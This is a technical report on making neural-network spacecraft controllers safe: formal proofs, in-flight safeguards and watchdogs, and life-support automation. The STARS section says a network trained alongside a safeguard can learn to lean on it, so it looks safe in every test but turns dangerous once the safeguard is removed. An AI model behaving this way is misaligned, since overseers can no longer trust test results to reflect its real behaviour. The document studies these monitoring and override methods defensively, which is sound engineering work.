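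For landings, *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo and colleagues at ESA, 2024) presents a method for calculating the probabilities of different outcomes. It starts from one planned path and a chosen event, such as reaching a certain altitude. The researchers derive a formula that relates small errors at the start to the craft's state at that event, and estimate how large those errors can be before the formula becomes unreliable. They can then calculate the spread of outcomes without running thousands of simulations, which they say may not be enough on their own to certify guidance and control networks.

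*High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (2025) applies this approach to a simulated landing on the comet 67P. The starting position is uncertain by 25 metres either way and the craft's mass by 0.1 kilograms. At 250 metres above the comet, the relative speed is below 0.23 metres per second in 99.76% of cases. The paper describes this as certifying that the network meets its requirement. This is weaker than a proof that covers every case, because about one landing in 400 would exceed that speed. The percentage also depends on the assumption that all starting errors within the stated range are equally likely.

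### Proofs without a time limit

Computing reachable sets proves nothing about what happens after the last step. Engineers can avoid this limit by finding a function V that gives every state a number, in such a way that checking a single step settles all later ones. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, require three things of V:

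- At every starting state, V is at most some number β.
- At every unsafe state, V is at least some larger number α.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least a fixed amount ε.

V starts at or below β and keeps falling until the craft reaches the goal, so V never rises to α on the way. If V also has a lowest possible value, it cannot fall forever, so the craft must eventually reach the goal.

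For the tiny docking network, V can simply be the distance x. Suppose the goal is to get within 0.1 metres, and any distance beyond 3 metres is unsafe. Then β is 2 and α is 3. Outside the goal the speed is always more than 0.1, so each half-minute step reduces the distance by at least 0.05 metres. The craft therefore never drifts out to 3 metres, and it reaches the goal within 38 steps. (From 2 metres it really takes six, but the proof does not need the exact number.)

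A Lyapunov function steadily decreases as the system approaches its target, and a barrier function separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Mandal and colleagues' V is both. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct commands in flight, but here V is part of a proof completed before launch.

A suitable V is rarely obvious for a real spacecraft. Mandal and colleagues trained a second neural network to serve as V for a docking task with the same speed limit. The verification program Marabou then searched for states that broke one of the conditions. Whenever it found one, the team added nearby states to the training data and retrained both the controller and V, until Marabou proved that no such state existed. The proof therefore applies to a controller that the team changed to make it provable. Such changes may not be possible for a controller that someone else has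 already trained and tested.

Both networks were small, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons in the controller and two of 30 in V. With a single V, the team could cover starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, but at 4 metres all five attempts ran past the 12-hour limit. The team then divided the approach into five stages, each with its own controller and V. Each stage brings the craft into a region that an earlier proof covers. This took about 5.7 hours and extended the proof to 11 metres, still far short of the 70 to 106 metres in the unsolved docking task.

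The team's simulations show why the effort is worthwhile. Before the retraining, the team simulated 4,000 approaches with each of several controllers. One with two layers of 32 neurons docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of runs. One with two layers of 64 obeyed it in every run, and one with two layers of 200 did so in 92%. Neither successful docking nor network size was a good guide to safety. Even 4,000 runs without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one run in 1,300 breaks the limit, whereas the proof rules out violations entirely as long as the model is right.

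Other proofs establish less. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) presents a method for proving that, from every state in a region, a docking craft gets closer to its target within some number of steps. Such a proof rules out the craft drifting away forever, but does not by itself show that it docks, since it could move closer and then back away.

In all these docking models, the craft moves in a flat plane, its position and speed are known exactly, and its thrusters respond immediately. The proof would no longer apply if a thruster responded late, as InnoCube's reaction wheels did. Engineers can add such a fault to the model and attempt the proof again, but each addition makes the calculation harder.

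### Large networks, cameras and long horizons

The difficulties in the small examples grow with the size of the network, because each layer can loosen the bounds a little and each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. The networks in the 2026 comparison had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, whereas the vision model that Church and Nikolian adapted to estimate a satellite's pose has 840 million weights.

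Long horizons add a similar problem. The most direct way to verify 50 control steps is to join 50 copies of the network, each feeding the next through the equations of motion. For a controller with two layers of 20 neurons, that means verifying 2,000 neurons. Mandal and colleagues' simulated craft needed at least 50 steps on average to dock, so they used V instead. Computing reachable sets step by step avoids the copies but lets errors build up. One task in the 2026 comparison involves balancing a pole on a cart for 500 steps, with a new command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. CORA completed the proof in just under four minutes, but only after the researchers shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each dimension.

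Cameras cause a more basic difficulty. The docking controllers have four inputs, two for position and two for speed, while even a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale image has 4,096. In 2025, Hobbs and colleagues described the docking proofs as state of the art but limited to few inputs and outputs and relatively simple motion. More computing power might help with the number of pixels. But a proof also needs an exact description of the images the camera could produce, with every combination of glare, shadow and dirt on the lens, and nobody knows how to write one.

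Engineers can avoid this problem by proving something about the controller alone, for example that it docks safely whenever the estimated orientation is within 2 degrees of the truth. They then have to show by testing that the vision network is that accurate. Even Church and Nikolian's best system made occasional gross errors, and the proof would not apply in those cases.

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) made some progress on scale in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. The size of the final conditions to check in their method depends on the widths of the network's last two layers, not on the number of layers. They applied it to docking, using a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to correct a conventional controller's commands. Their model allows each thruster to be up to 5% stronger or weaker than commanded.

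The proof compares two docking approaches that start identically but meet different disturbances. With the new method, the total difference between the two paths is shown to be at most 1.23 times the total difference between the disturbances (each total is the square root of a sum of squares). The full calculation, which does not scale well, gives a limit of 1.15, and the older scalable method gives 1.79. The new method therefore loses little accuracy, at least on a network with few layers. The proof limits how strongly disturbances affect the path but does not show that the craft obeys the docking speed limit.

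Training a network to be easy to verify may bring larger gains. One task in the 2026 comparison has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. Researchers trained one in the usual way and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to complete the proof for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the other. Software improvements also cut the time for some of JuliaReach's proofs by more than half in a year, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the programs solved essentially the same tasks in 2026 as in 2025.

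### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that such proofs used to be too expensive for almost everyone.

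According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs entering the libraries at 239 specified points finish normally, without a crash or memory error, for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

People can trust a proof written by a language model without trusting the model. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if the model writes nonsense, because a small, separate program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones.

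This could help spacecraft a great deal, because a neural network sits inside a lot of ordinary code that reads sensors, converts numbers and passes on commands. An AI could now plausibly prove that a number conversion like the one that failed on Ariane 5 never overflows, but only for the range of values that engineers specify. Anthropic's proofs cover only test programs that run one task at a time, so similar proofs would not have caught Remote Agent's deadlock.

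Such proofs help much less with the network itself. The code that runs a network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions. A proof that this loop never crashes is useful, but the loop would run equally well with weights that make the spacecraft collide with its target. Whether the commands are safe depends on the weights, the spacecraft's motion and the range of starting states.

Mandal and colleagues already divide the work much as Kleppmann describes, since training produces a V and a separate program checks it. But a checker can follow a written proof step by step, whereas checking V requires a search through the network's possible behaviour, which is the slow part. AI might speed up this search by suggesting a better V or a better way to split the states. It could also prove that verification programs such as Marabou are correct. These programs are ordinary software, and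 a bug in one could lead engineers to accept a false proof about a network.

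## Checking and overriding an AI controller during flight

Engineers can also check a network's commands during flight instead of proving beforehand that the network is safe. In this approach, called run time assurance, a separate mechanism passes on each command that would keep the craft within set limits, and changes or replaces any that would not. The mechanism can be simple because it only has to keep the craft within those limits, not carry out the mission well. Engineers can therefore concentrate their proofs on the mechanism instead of the network.

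Fighter jets already carry a system that can override the controller in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight in May 2016 on which an F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn. The jet fell from over 5,100 metres to under 2,500 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up about 900 metres above the ground. The system overrode a human pilot in this case, but the same mechanism works with any controller.

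Run time assurance avoids two of the main difficulties with proofs about networks. The safeguard does not become harder to verify as the network grows, and engineers do not have to verify it again when they retrain the network. But Hobbs and colleagues say that run time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. A safeguard against collisions will not make a spacecraft dock, and a bad network could use up the spacecraft's fuel while the safeguard keeps correcting it.

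### A docking example

Suppose a spacecraft is r metres from a docking port and closing at v metres per second, and its thrusters can slow it by at most a metres per second every second. It needs v²/2a metres to stop, so it can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ar

With r = 50 and a = 0.01, the speed limit is 1 metre per second. A craft moving at 1.2 metres per second when it is 50 metres from the port needs 72 metres to stop, so no command can prevent the collision. The safeguard therefore has to act while the craft can still recover.

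Now suppose the craft is 50 metres away and closing at 0.9 metres per second, and its network gives a new command every 10 seconds. To save time, the network commands an acceleration of 0.01 towards the port. The safeguard calculates where this would lead:

| Command for the next 10 seconds | Distance afterwards | Speed afterwards | Limit at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's command: speed up at 0.01 | 40.5 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.90 m/s |
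| Backup's command: brake at 0.01 | 41.5 m | 0.80 m/s | 0.91 m/s |
| Smallest correction: speed up at 0.0005 | 41.0 m | 0.905 m/s | 0.905 m/s |

In this example, the network's command would break the limit. A switching safeguard hands control to a backup controller, which here brakes as hard as it can. A correcting safeguard, often called a filter, searches for the safe command closest to the network's, which here leaves the craft almost coasting.

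Many filters work by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. Let the margin be h = 2ar − v², which is 0.19 for this craft. If the craft accelerates at u, the margin shrinks at a rate of 2v(a + u). An engineer might allow it to shrink by at most 10% per second:

2v(a + u) ≤ 0.1h

With the numbers above, u can be at most about 0.0006. As the margin approaches zero, the largest permitted u approaches −0.01, which is full braking. The filter therefore intervenes gently at first and more firmly near the limit. A function used in this way is called a control barrier function. It is related to the barrier functions used in proofs but is applied during flight.

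The guarantee holds only if the craft can brake at the assumed rate a. Suppose a thruster fault halves the real braking to 0.005 metres per second squared while the craft is at the limit, 50 metres away and closing at 1 metre per second. It now needs 100 metres to stop, so it hits the port at √(1 − 2 × 0.005 × 50), or about 0.7 metres per second, even though the safeguard worked as designed. The fault would soon be detectable from the craft's speed, but the safeguard would already be commanding full braking and could do no more.

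Engineers can allow for such errors in advance. If they assume that braking may be as weak as 0.005 metres per second squared, the speed limit at 50 metres falls to 0.71 metres per second. If they instead assume full braking but a delay of up to 20 seconds, like that of InnoCube's reaction wheels, the limit is 0.82 metres per second. Each allowance slows every approach, even when nothing is wrong, and the guarantee still covers only the errors that engineers allowed for.

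### Rules about the present and predictions of the future

The docking rule is a formula that needs only the current distance and speed. When a craft moves in three dimensions under several limits, engineers may not find such a formula, or may find only one that is far too cautious. The safeguard can instead simulate what would happen if the backup took over after the network's next command. If the simulated craft stays within its limits, the safeguard allows the command. Engineers call a safeguard explicit if it uses a formula and implicit if it uses a simulation.

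A look-ahead must end in a state where the craft can safely stay, since otherwise it shows only that the next few moments are safe. For a craft near another satellite, that state could be a parking orbit, an elliptical path around the target that the craft can follow without using fuel. But small prediction errors can grow with time, so a longer look-ahead is less accurate.

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, tried all four combinations on a simulated 12-kilogram craft. It started 9.85 kilometres from its target under an aggressive conventional controller that ignored the limits. One limit was a speed of 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.004 for every metre of distance. All four safeguards kept the craft within its limits, but their average computing times differed widely:

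| | Formula | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a backup | 1 | 11.3 |
| Correct the command | 3.25 | 13.3 |

Times are given as multiples of the fastest time. The team recommends formulas where engineers can find them. For real operations, it recommends correction if the computer is fast enough, because correction interferes less and handles several limits better. The switching safeguard with look-ahead "chattered", rapidly handing control back and forth. One fix is to latch the switch, so that the backup keeps control until the craft meets a stated release condition.

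The craft had plenty of braking power. At 50 metres, halving it would have done no harm, because the speed limit there was about 0.4 metres per second and the craft could stop from that speed in about 1 metre. The simulation also used the same equations of motion as the safeguards, so it is good evidence that the methods work when the model is right, but it did not test them with a wrong model. The look-ahead covered only 5 seconds, which is probably too short to show the craft reaching a parking orbit.

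### InnoCube's safety cage

The InnoCube satellite flew with a simpler safeguard, which its team calls a safety cage, after a design that the European handbook recommends. Djebko and colleagues began by listing the ways in which the learned controller could endanger the satellite. The main danger was a fast spin, which could strain the flexible antennas, weaken the radio link and reduce solar power. They set these limits:

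- The satellite could turn at no more than 20 degrees per second about each axis.
- Two of the reaction wheels could spin at up to 1,500 revolutions per minute, and the third at up to 700.
- A wheel's speed could change by at most 100 revolutions per minute each second.
- An experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

The software cut back commands that would have exceeded the wheel limits. A separate monitoring program ran alongside the control loop and checked the satellite's telemetry against the rules. If the satellite turned too fast, the program would switch off the network and leave the satellite idle, with no commands going to the wheels. After a set time, it would also cut the wheels' power.

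Cutting the power carries some risk, because a wheel that slows down passes its rotation to the satellite. Based on the team's figures for the wheels and the satellite, a wheel that stops from 1,500 revolutions per minute changes the satellite's turning rate by about 12 degrees per second. The satellite turns most easily about its long axis, where a wheel that stops from only 700 revolutions per minute changes the rate by about 24 degrees per second. The wheel limits therefore greatly reduce the danger of a fast spin after a shutdown, but do not completely eliminate it.

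Idling was still a safe response because this satellite's solar panels supply enough power even while it tumbles. It was not close to another craft, and its wheels could not change its orbit, so it could wait for an operator to reset it. A satellite with a single panel that had to face the Sun might have run out of power before the operator reset it.

In the network's last round of training, the team penalised turning faster than 10 degrees per second to keep the network well within the cage's limits. The cage never had to intervene, so the flights show that a network can work within such limits, but they did not test whether the cage would stop a faulty network in time.

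*Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes another satellite with simple safeguards around experimental AI software. The flight computer controls the power to the experiment and usually leaves it on for less than an hour. The software runs in containers with limited access to files, and two processor cores are reserved for incoming commands. None of these measures relies on a model of how the satellite moves, so errors in such a model cannot weaken them. They work well when the AI software can be switched off without harm.

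### The BetterNet watchdog

A watchdog monitors a controller and warns of trouble but does not change its commands. The Aerospace Corporation developed one called BetterNet for the network on its CubeSat. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a requested direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team recorded the values inside the network during simulated runs, then fitted a statistical model that uses those values to predict whether the network will meet both requirements (Hobbs et al., 2026). BetterNet also calculates an outlier score, which measures how much the current situation differs from the simulated runs.

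The team evaluated BetterNet on data from the flight. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the network missed the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That is enough time for software to respond, and perhaps for a person on the ground. The outlier score stayed low, which means the situation resembled the simulations, so there is some reason to trust the prediction.

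This is encouraging, but one event cannot show how often BetterNet would raise a false alarm. A prediction of poor performance also does not distinguish a failing network from an impossible task. In this case the network was avoiding the Sun, not malfunctioning. If the Sun came within 15 degrees of that direction, no controller could have met both requirements, and switching to a backup would not have helped.

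The outlier score could be more useful for events like Schiaparelli's violent swinging, which nobody had simulated. This flight did not test the score on such an event. BetterNet is also fitted to simulated data, so it could be wrong in the same situations as the network. ECSS advises against this dependence with the rule "Do not mitigate ML [machine learning] with more ML". The Aerospace Corporation's answer is to combine the watchdog with guardrails that enforce fixed limits.

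The 2026 paper leaves the results for those guardrails to later work but explains one difficulty with them. When a network only chooses pointing directions, as the CubeSat's did, a guardrail at that level can adjust a requested direction or switch to another controller, but it cannot directly limit torque. Such guardrails also tend to intervene earlier than necessary.

### The STARS programme

The CubeSat's network grew out of Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), a three-year programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The programme's hypothetical mission was to fly one or more small craft around a satellite and inspect it. In the design Hobbs and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper, a learned controller proposes each movement and a filter enforces the limits. A human operator supervises and can send commands that override the controller.

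The STARS team designed its safeguards to enforce 14 limits at once, including limits on distance, speed, temperature, battery charge and pointing near the Sun. One requires that the craft not drift into the satellite if its thrusters fail. A single filter handles most of the limits. A separate switch enforces the limit on total fuel use, which does not fit the mathematics of barrier functions.

The team also studied networks trained with the safeguard already in place. The safeguard can guide a network towards safe behaviour, but if the reward does not penalise interventions, the network learns to rely on the safeguard in risky situations instead of handling them safely itself. Such a network could appear safe in every test but become dangerous if the safeguard were switched off.

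The filters are fast enough for small flight computers. On commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, the networks and most versions of the filter each took well under 2 milliseconds, while a controller that gives ten commands a second has 100 milliseconds to compute each one. The filter needed less time when the network's commands were already safe.

In the laboratory, the controller and filter flew drones that stood in for satellites and kept them within the limits despite real disturbances. In another test, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person with a joystick took the place of the unverified controller, and the safeguard kept a laser beam, representing a sensor's line of sight, out of a forbidden zone. These tests show that the method can work with real hardware and noise. STARS did not test it in orbit, and left for later work any study of how well operators could use the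 system.

### Needless interventions

A safeguard can end a mission by reacting to a problem that does not exist. On the NEAR probe, a threshold set too low aborted a major engine burn. Suppose a monitor checks a craft once a second, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. During a 15-minute test like InnoCube's, the chance of a false alarm is less than 0.1%. On a seven-month flight to Mars, the monitor would make about 18 million checks and raise about 18 false alarms. If each alarm switched off the controller until someone on Earth reset it, a false alarm during arrival could end the mission.

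On InnoCube, the measured speed of one wheel once jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute, although the satellite's motion did not change. That wheel's limit was 700, so a similar error at 520 could have pushed the reading over the limit and triggered a needless shutdown. The false readings occurred at low speeds, so the measured speed stayed below the limit.

A monitor can wait for several bad readings in a row before raising an alarm. If false readings are independent, requiring two makes false alarms far rarer but delays the alarm by one second. That delay is too long in some situations, and waiting does not help when a sensor sticks at a wrong value.

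A better remedy is to make the first response a mild one. Dunlap and colleagues propose four stages:

- Plan A is the main controller.
- Plan B is a filter that corrects single commands and then returns control.
- Plan C is a latched backup that takes the craft to a parking orbit, for example when an operator wants to investigate.
- Plan D is safe mode, which prevents the complete loss of the craft.

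A false alarm at Plan B does little harm because the craft continues its work. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) similarly argue against safeguards that respond to every problem by stopping the mission. They also expect correction to make flight tests more productive, since a test can continue near a limit instead of ending there. A correction can still do harm if it interrupts a burn that has to finish on time, so Plan B needs sensible limits.

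### Limits that conflict

A spacecraft may be unable to meet two limits at once, even if it can easily meet either one alone. The CubeSat's two requirements conflict whenever the Sun is too close to the requested direction. A filter that enforces both without exception then has no command it can allow.

*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn and Hamilton, 2024) tests a single filter that enforces many such limits on a simulated satellite. The filter has to keep the antenna suitably pointed during contact with the ground, protect the sensors, limit heating, maintain enough power and prevent the satellite from turning too fast. These limits may conflict so that no compromise exists, but when one does, a filter that considers them all together can find it where separate safeguards might not. For example, a separate safeguard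 for heat could turn the satellite away from the ground station.

Engineers therefore divide limits into hard ones, which the craft must never break, and soft ones, which it may break when it has no alternative. They also rank the limits. In Dunlap and colleagues' fastest safeguard, the speed limit that depends on distance takes priority over the general one. The STARS interface lets operators rank limits by dragging them up or down a list, change their values, or turn them off.

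A fixed ranking of priorities can be wrong in an unexpected situation. For example, an overheating satellite that must face the Sun to charge should cool first if its battery is full, but may have to charge first if the battery is almost empty. Operators can change the ranking if they have contact with the satellite and enough time. Otherwise, engineers have to write rules for such cases in advance, and every extra rule makes the safeguard harder to check.

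### A safeguard that relies on the same faulty sensor

A separate safeguard gives little protection if it receives the same wrong information as the controller. Suppose the docking craft's distance sensor reads 50 metres when the true distance is 25. The safeguard allows a speed of 1 metre per second because the craft can stop from that speed in 50 metres. Even braking at full strength from then on, the craft hits the port at about 0.7 metres per second, just as it did with half its braking. Schiaparelli's software calculated that the lander was below the ground. A safeguard using the same estimate would not have stopped the lander from releasing its parachute.

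A second source of information is the obvious way to check an AI controller. For a lunar lander that measures its height with a laser, ECSS suggests adding one or two spare lasers or a camera. The software can usually reject a wrong measurement if it has two others to compare it with, but if it has only two in total, it can detect a disagreement without being able to tell which is right. Identical sensors may also fail together, as Ariane 5's two inertial reference units did, so a camera may protect the lander better than a second laser, even if it is less accurate. ECSS also recommends that the safeguard and the network share as little hardware as possible in more critical systems, including memory and power supplies.

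The safeguard can also allow for uncertain measurements. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) says that a craft about to capture a satellite may have to slow down or look at its target again if its observations are old or poor. In the docking example, if the true distance could be 10 metres less than the measured 50, the speed limit falls from 1 to 0.89 metres per second. The STARS researchers have developed filters that tolerate bounded disturbances, and others for sudden faults that change the craft's state. Such methods help only if the real error stays within the assumed range, and errors can be very large. Schiaparelli's estimate of its orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees.

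A timer, such as InnoCube's 15-minute limit, still works when every motion sensor is wrong. It can limit how long a fault lasts, but a docking craft can crash long before the time runs out.

### No safe state to fall back on

Whenever a backup controller takes over, it needs a safe state to bring the vehicle to. A drone can land, and a satellite near another one may be able to enter a parking orbit. A lander in the last minute of its descent has neither option, and it will fall if it switches off its engine.

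In that case the backup has to complete the mission. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) distinguish a recovery guardrail, which only prevents a particular violation, from a reversionary one, which hands over to another controller that can complete the mission. For a landing, that controller could be conventional guidance that uses more fuel or lands less precisely. ECSS gives the example of a lunar lander that combines a learned and a conventional estimate of its height, with more weight on the conventional one as it nears the surface.

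The handover can be dangerous. ECSS warns that a craft may pass through other unsafe states between the state that triggered the safeguard and the one the backup is aiming for. Suppose a lunar lander has tipped over so far that the backup must spend 5 seconds turning it upright before firing the engine. During that time the lander falls an extra 20 metres and gains about 8 metres per second of downward speed. The safeguard has to take over early enough for the backup to turn the lander upright and still brake in time.

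Relying on a backup to finish the landing limits what the learned controller may do. Suppose the network could save fuel by waiting until 1.5 kilometres above the surface to start braking, but the backup must start at 2 kilometres to land safely. The safeguard must then intervene at 2 kilometres, which prevents the fuel saving. To use more of the network's ability, engineers would need a better backup, or enough evidence about the network to let it continue past the point where the backup could still land safely.

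## Life support as a test of the requirements

A crew has to keep breathing the cabin air while someone looks for a life-support fault, but the air usually changes slowly enough to leave people hours to respond. This makes life support a good test of when software needs authority to act and when it only needs to advise the crew.

### What the system controls

The system has to hold the total pressure steady, remove trace gases given off by people and equipment, and keep several other quantities within limits. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) gives target ranges of 20 to 25 °C for temperature, 30 to 60% for humidity and 145 to 155 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for the partial pressure of oxygen. It also gives a minimum of 2.5 litres of drinking water per person per day. A gas's partial pressure is its share of the total pressure, which is about 760 mmHg at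 sea level. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) sets a limit of 3 mmHg for carbon dioxide, averaged over an hour.

*Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025) describes how the life-support machines on the International Space Station (ISS) depend on one another. A cooling unit condenses the moisture from breath and sweat. The water processor purifies this moisture together with water distilled from urine. The oxygen generator then splits some of the clean water into oxygen and hydrogen. If the station has a working Sabatier reactor, the reactor combines the hydrogen with carbon dioxide from the air to make methane and more water.

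Four people use about 3.3 kilograms of oxygen a day, which takes 3.7 litres of water to make. The reactor can return at most half of that water, because the rest of the hydrogen ends up in the methane.

Because of these links, a fault in one machine can cause symptoms in another. In one ISS module, the carbon dioxide remover gets its cool, dry air from a single cooling unit, and if that unit fails, the remover has to shut down. A worn cooling unit can also let water through, which shortens the life of the remover's drying bed. Someone who replaces parts of the remover when carbon dioxide rises may therefore leave the original fault in the cooling unit unrepaired.

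### Automation and mission control on the ISS

Each machine has its own conventional controller. For example, the oxygen generator's controller shuts the generator down if a sensor detects hydrogen in the oxygen. Coordination between machines is much less automated. The station's software can add oxygen to the cabin by itself, but ground controllers typically manage this.

*Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) reports that NASA originally planned a supervisory controller for the whole life support system but found this infeasible in the early 1990s. The 2004 specification for the water system still required it to detect, isolate and recover from faults automatically. NASA deleted that requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement.

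Software acts first in an emergency. *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations* (Chen, Walker and Williams, 2025) describes the automatic responses. When pressure drops fast, the software closes the valves that lead outside, stops the fans and cuts off gas supplies so that the crew can measure the leak. When a detector senses smoke, the software stops the ventilation and the oxygen supply, and cuts the power if the smoke is inside an equipment rack. Among toxic releases, only an ammonia leak into the internal cooling loop triggers an automatic alarm. NASA recounts one such alarm at 2:49 a.m. Houston time, when the flight controller expected the crew to put on masks while ground controllers checked the data.

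The crew then takes over. In *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions*, Tobias and McMillan (2023) write that crews train to respond without mission control or working computers, although life-support specialists are on duty in mission control day and night.

Even these simple written rules can interact badly. During preparations for a spacewalk, a false pressure alarm caused the software to let air into the airlock. The rush of air stirred up dust, which set off the smoke detectors. Engineers have since changed the software to ignore smoke detectors while it responds to a pressure loss.

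### How much time a fault leaves

Suppose the carbon dioxide remover stops in a 100-cubic-metre cabin with four people, each exhaling about 1 kilogram of the gas a day. The rise in partial pressure follows from the ideal gas law:

rise = nRT/V

Here n is the amount of gas, R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and V is the volume. Four kilograms of carbon dioxide is about 91 moles, so at 22 °C the rise is 91 × 8.31 × 295 / 100, or about 2,230 pascals. That is 17 mmHg a day, or 0.7 mmHg an hour, so a rise of 5 mmHg takes about seven hours.

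If carbon dioxide in the cabin starts at 2 mmHg, it passes NASA's limit in about an hour and a half and reaches 7 mmHg after seven hours. Astronauts have reported headaches at 2.8 to 4.5 mmHg, and fatigue and nausea above that. These symptoms are unpleasant but leave time for repairs. On Apollo 13, carbon dioxide reached 14.9 mmHg before the crew followed instructions from the ground to adapt spare filters with plastic bags and tape. The example cabin would take more than 18 hours to reach that level.

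Carbon dioxide builds up faster when the crew is active. By NASA's figures, a person exercising hard gives off 11 times as much as a sleeping one. With all four crew members asleep, the 5 mmHg rise would take about 11 hours, but half an hour of hard exercise by all four would add 2.5 mmHg. On the ISS, with about 900 cubic metres of air and seven people, a 5 mmHg rise would take about a day and a half.

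For a leak, ISS crews calculate the reserve time, which is how long they have until the pressure falls to 490 mmHg and some essential equipment stops working:

reserve time = (P/r) × ln(P/490)

Here P is the present pressure and r is the rate of loss per minute. The station's threshold for a rapid depressurisation is 0.87 mmHg a minute, about the rate from a hole a centimetre wide. At that rate, the station has a reserve time of more than six hours from a starting pressure of 760 mmHg. The same hole would leave 43 minutes in the 100-cubic-metre cabin and less than eight minutes in NASA's Orion capsule, which has about 2% of the station's volume. Crews on the ISS stop searching for a leak when 10 minutes remain, so under that rule Orion's crew would have no time to search. Orion also has no separate section to seal off.

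Fire has no comparable formula, but a crew member's emergency oxygen bottle lasts only about seven minutes.

| Fault in the 100 m³ cabin | Time available | Suitable first response |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen supply stops | 13 hours to fall from 155 to 145 mmHg | Crew, with advice |
| Carbon dioxide removal stops | 7 hours to rise by 5 mmHg | Crew, with advice |
| Centimetre-wide hole | 43 minutes to reach 490 mmHg | Automatic closing of valves, then crew |
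| Hole with ten times the area | 4 minutes | Automatic closing of valves and retreat to a sealed craft |
| Fire | Minutes | Automatic shutdown of fans and oxygen, then crew |

The fastest responses, such as closing valves and stopping fans, do not need AI because they follow the same few steps every time. Machine learning is more useful for diagnosis, where the cause may lie in any of several connected machines. But diagnosis usually matters most in slow faults, which leave people time to check the software's answer. The case for giving AI control of life support is therefore weaker than one might expect from the danger to the crew.

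There are exceptions. Advice is useless if nobody is awake or well enough to follow it, or if the habitat is empty between visits. Finding a leak within minutes in a small craft might also require faster reasoning than people can manage.

The people likely to use these systems are also cautious. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) surveyed 25 people, most of whom had been astronauts or had taken part in simulated missions. None wanted fully autonomous decisions, and they were least willing to accept risk in life support and navigation. The survey was small and voluntary, and it measured preferences rather than safety.

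### The urine processor that worked on Earth

The ISS urine processor passed its tests on the ground and then failed in orbit because weightlessness had changed the crew's urine. Engineers designed it to recover 85% of the water by distillation, and it did so in tests with urine collected on Earth, according to *Ion Exchange Technology Development in Support of the Urine Processor Assembly*. After it entered service in November 2008, calcium sulfate (gypsum) formed inside the distillation unit and disabled it.

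People lose bone in weightlessness and excrete the calcium. Muirhead, Carter and colleagues, in *Preventing Precipitation in the ISS Urine Processor*, explain that the extra calcium combined with sulfate from the sulfuric acid used to treat the urine, forming gypsum. Distillation made the problem worse, because removing 85% of the water leaves dissolved substances 6.7 times as concentrated. Roughly speaking, gypsum forms when the product of the calcium and sulfate concentrations exceeds a limit, and distillation raises that product about 44-fold. If the product was 80% of the limit in the ground tests, 30% more calcium would push it over.

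Operators reduced the recovery to 70%, at which the product rises only 11-fold. Broyan, Pickering and colleagues note in *Evaluation of Technologies to Prevent Precipitation During Water Recovery from Urine* that this substantially increased the water that had to come from Earth. NASA later replaced the sulfuric acid with phosphoric acid, which left less sulfate to form gypsum. The station's water recovery has since reached 98%, as Space.com reported in *NASA just recycled 98% of all astronaut pee and sweat*.

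The machine had no manufacturing defect, but the tests left out urine from people living in weightlessness. Doctors already knew about the bone loss, so engineers could have added calcium to the test urine, but the connection was not obvious to them. Popular Science (2010) still described the calcium explanation as an unproven theory in January of that year. A learned controller trained on the ground tests would also have treated 85% recovery as safe.

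### Lessons from closed chambers

Sealing people in a chamber with the equipment tests each machine and the connections between machines. In a 1966 test that Jones describes, the equipment recycled part of the air and water without central control. This was possible because the chamber held so much air that oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity changed slowly. A large volume of air can therefore partly replace sophisticated control, but a small habitat lacks this advantage.

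In a later 90-day test, NASA used layered planning and control software to manage the movement and storage of gases between chambers. A system with the same design ran a ground-based water-recovery plant day and night for 16 months. This is good evidence that autonomous life support can work for long periods, but not that learned control can, because the software used programmed procedures and planning.

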